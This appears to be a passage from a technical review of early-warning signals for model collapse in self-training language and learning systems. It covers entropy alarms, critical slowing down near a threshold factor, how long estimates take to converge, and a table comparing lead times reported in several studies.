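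Slowing down can precede a jump as well as a gradual transition, because it occurs when the old state is losing its stability, however far away the new state is. Truong and Truong reason that it belongs only to gradual transitions, but the transitions ecologists most often study are jumps, as the glossary in O'Brien and colleagues shows.

The claim is more reasonable if it refers only to the level of entropy. If each round trains on 100,000 sampled outputs, random fluctuations lower average entropy by only about 0.04 nats, or 1%, as α rises from 0.9 to 1.0. An operator who plotted entropy alone would see almost no change, even though recovery had become much slower.

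A system may also collapse before it reaches the threshold. In Truong and Truong's experiments with a small neural network, both the healthy and the collapsed state were stable when α was between 97% and 100% of its critical value, so one large disturbance in that range could make the system collapse.

The collapse is "sudden" in the sense that the system's final state changes abruptly at the threshold, but the system can take a long time to reach that state. The paper proves that, just above the threshold, the time to collapse is inversely proportional to the distance from the threshold. At α = 1.01, a small imbalance takes about 100 rounds to double, so a monitor could have plenty of time to notice the decline after it starts.

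### Before the threshold and after it

The signals can give warning before the threshold only if the system approaches it slowly. Many self-training systems start past it. For example, a sampling temperature of 0.7 corresponds to α = 1.43, and in this model more than 30% of each round's data would have to come from outside to keep the system stable. With less outside data, the decline starts in the first round, so a monitor can detect it only after it has begun.

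Zhang's story models also sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If the real stories acted like the evenly spread data in the model, the factor would be 0.71 with 50% synthetic text and 1.07 with 75%. The runs would have crossed the threshold in generation 3, one generation before the median entropy alarm. The comparison is rough because real stories are not evenly spread and the story models also left out unlikely words when generating text. But it suggests that the entropy alarm detected a decline that was already under way. The synthetic share also rose too quickly to observe a slower recovery.

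Slowing down could be a more useful warning sign when conditions change gradually, for example if the share of human labels shrinks over several years. The ratio of successive changes on the fixed probe set, which Hardt uses to measure the strength of feedback, plays the same role as the factor in the table. If this ratio slowly rises from 0.75 towards 1, the model is taking longer to settle after each disturbance.

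Measuring such a trend takes many updates. If the true autocorrelation is 0.9, an estimate from 52 weekly updates is typically off by about 0.06, too much to distinguish 0.90 from 0.95 reliably. Reducing the error to 0.02 takes about 475 updates, which is nine years of weekly retraining, or 99 days for a product that updates every five hours. The operator already knows the sampling temperature and can count the fresh labels, so tracking these causes directly gives an earlier warning with less effort.

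### Lead times compared

The operator also has to convert a lead time in generations or training steps into hours. Two generations take two weeks for a model that retrains weekly but ten hours for one that retrains every five hours. The operator then has to subtract the time it takes to compute the signal, check the alarm and prepare clean data. If the next round's training data are already complete when the alarm fires, the operator also loses one of the two generations.

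None of the lead times or delays below comes from a deployed system.

| System | Signal | Definition of failure | Lead time or delay | Measured in deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story models, five runs (Zhang) | Entropy below half its start | Perplexity above five times its low | Median lead of 2 generations | No |
| GPT-2 (Zhang) | Entropy below half its start | Perplexity above five times its low | Lead of 3 generations | No |
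| GPT-2 (Zhang) | Entropy below half its start | Perplexity above twice its low | No lead | No |
| GPT-2 with 10% real text (Zhang) | Entropy below half its start | Perplexity above five times its low | False alarm at generation 2 | No |
| Household-task agents (Wang) | Entropy, prediction accuracy and length combined | Success rate of 6.5% or less, with no recovery | Leads of 73, 53 and 13 steps | No |
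| Reinforcement learning runs (Verma) | Entropy and other training signals | Visible break in the reward curve | Lead of 30 to 100 steps in most failed runs | No |
| Model with too much fine-tuning (*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*) | Entropy | Fewer problems solved in ten attempts | No clear lead | No |
| Adapting image classifiers (Schirmer and colleagues) | Error bound from the model's uncertainty | Average error above the limit | Delay of less than 25 steps under severe noise | No |
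| Replayed film recommender (Mullett) | 105 settings of standard detectors | Failure to recover films the user liked | No setting met the false-alarm limits | No |
| Cursor's coding assistant | Share of requests answered with an edit | None published | None published | Signal yes, timing no |
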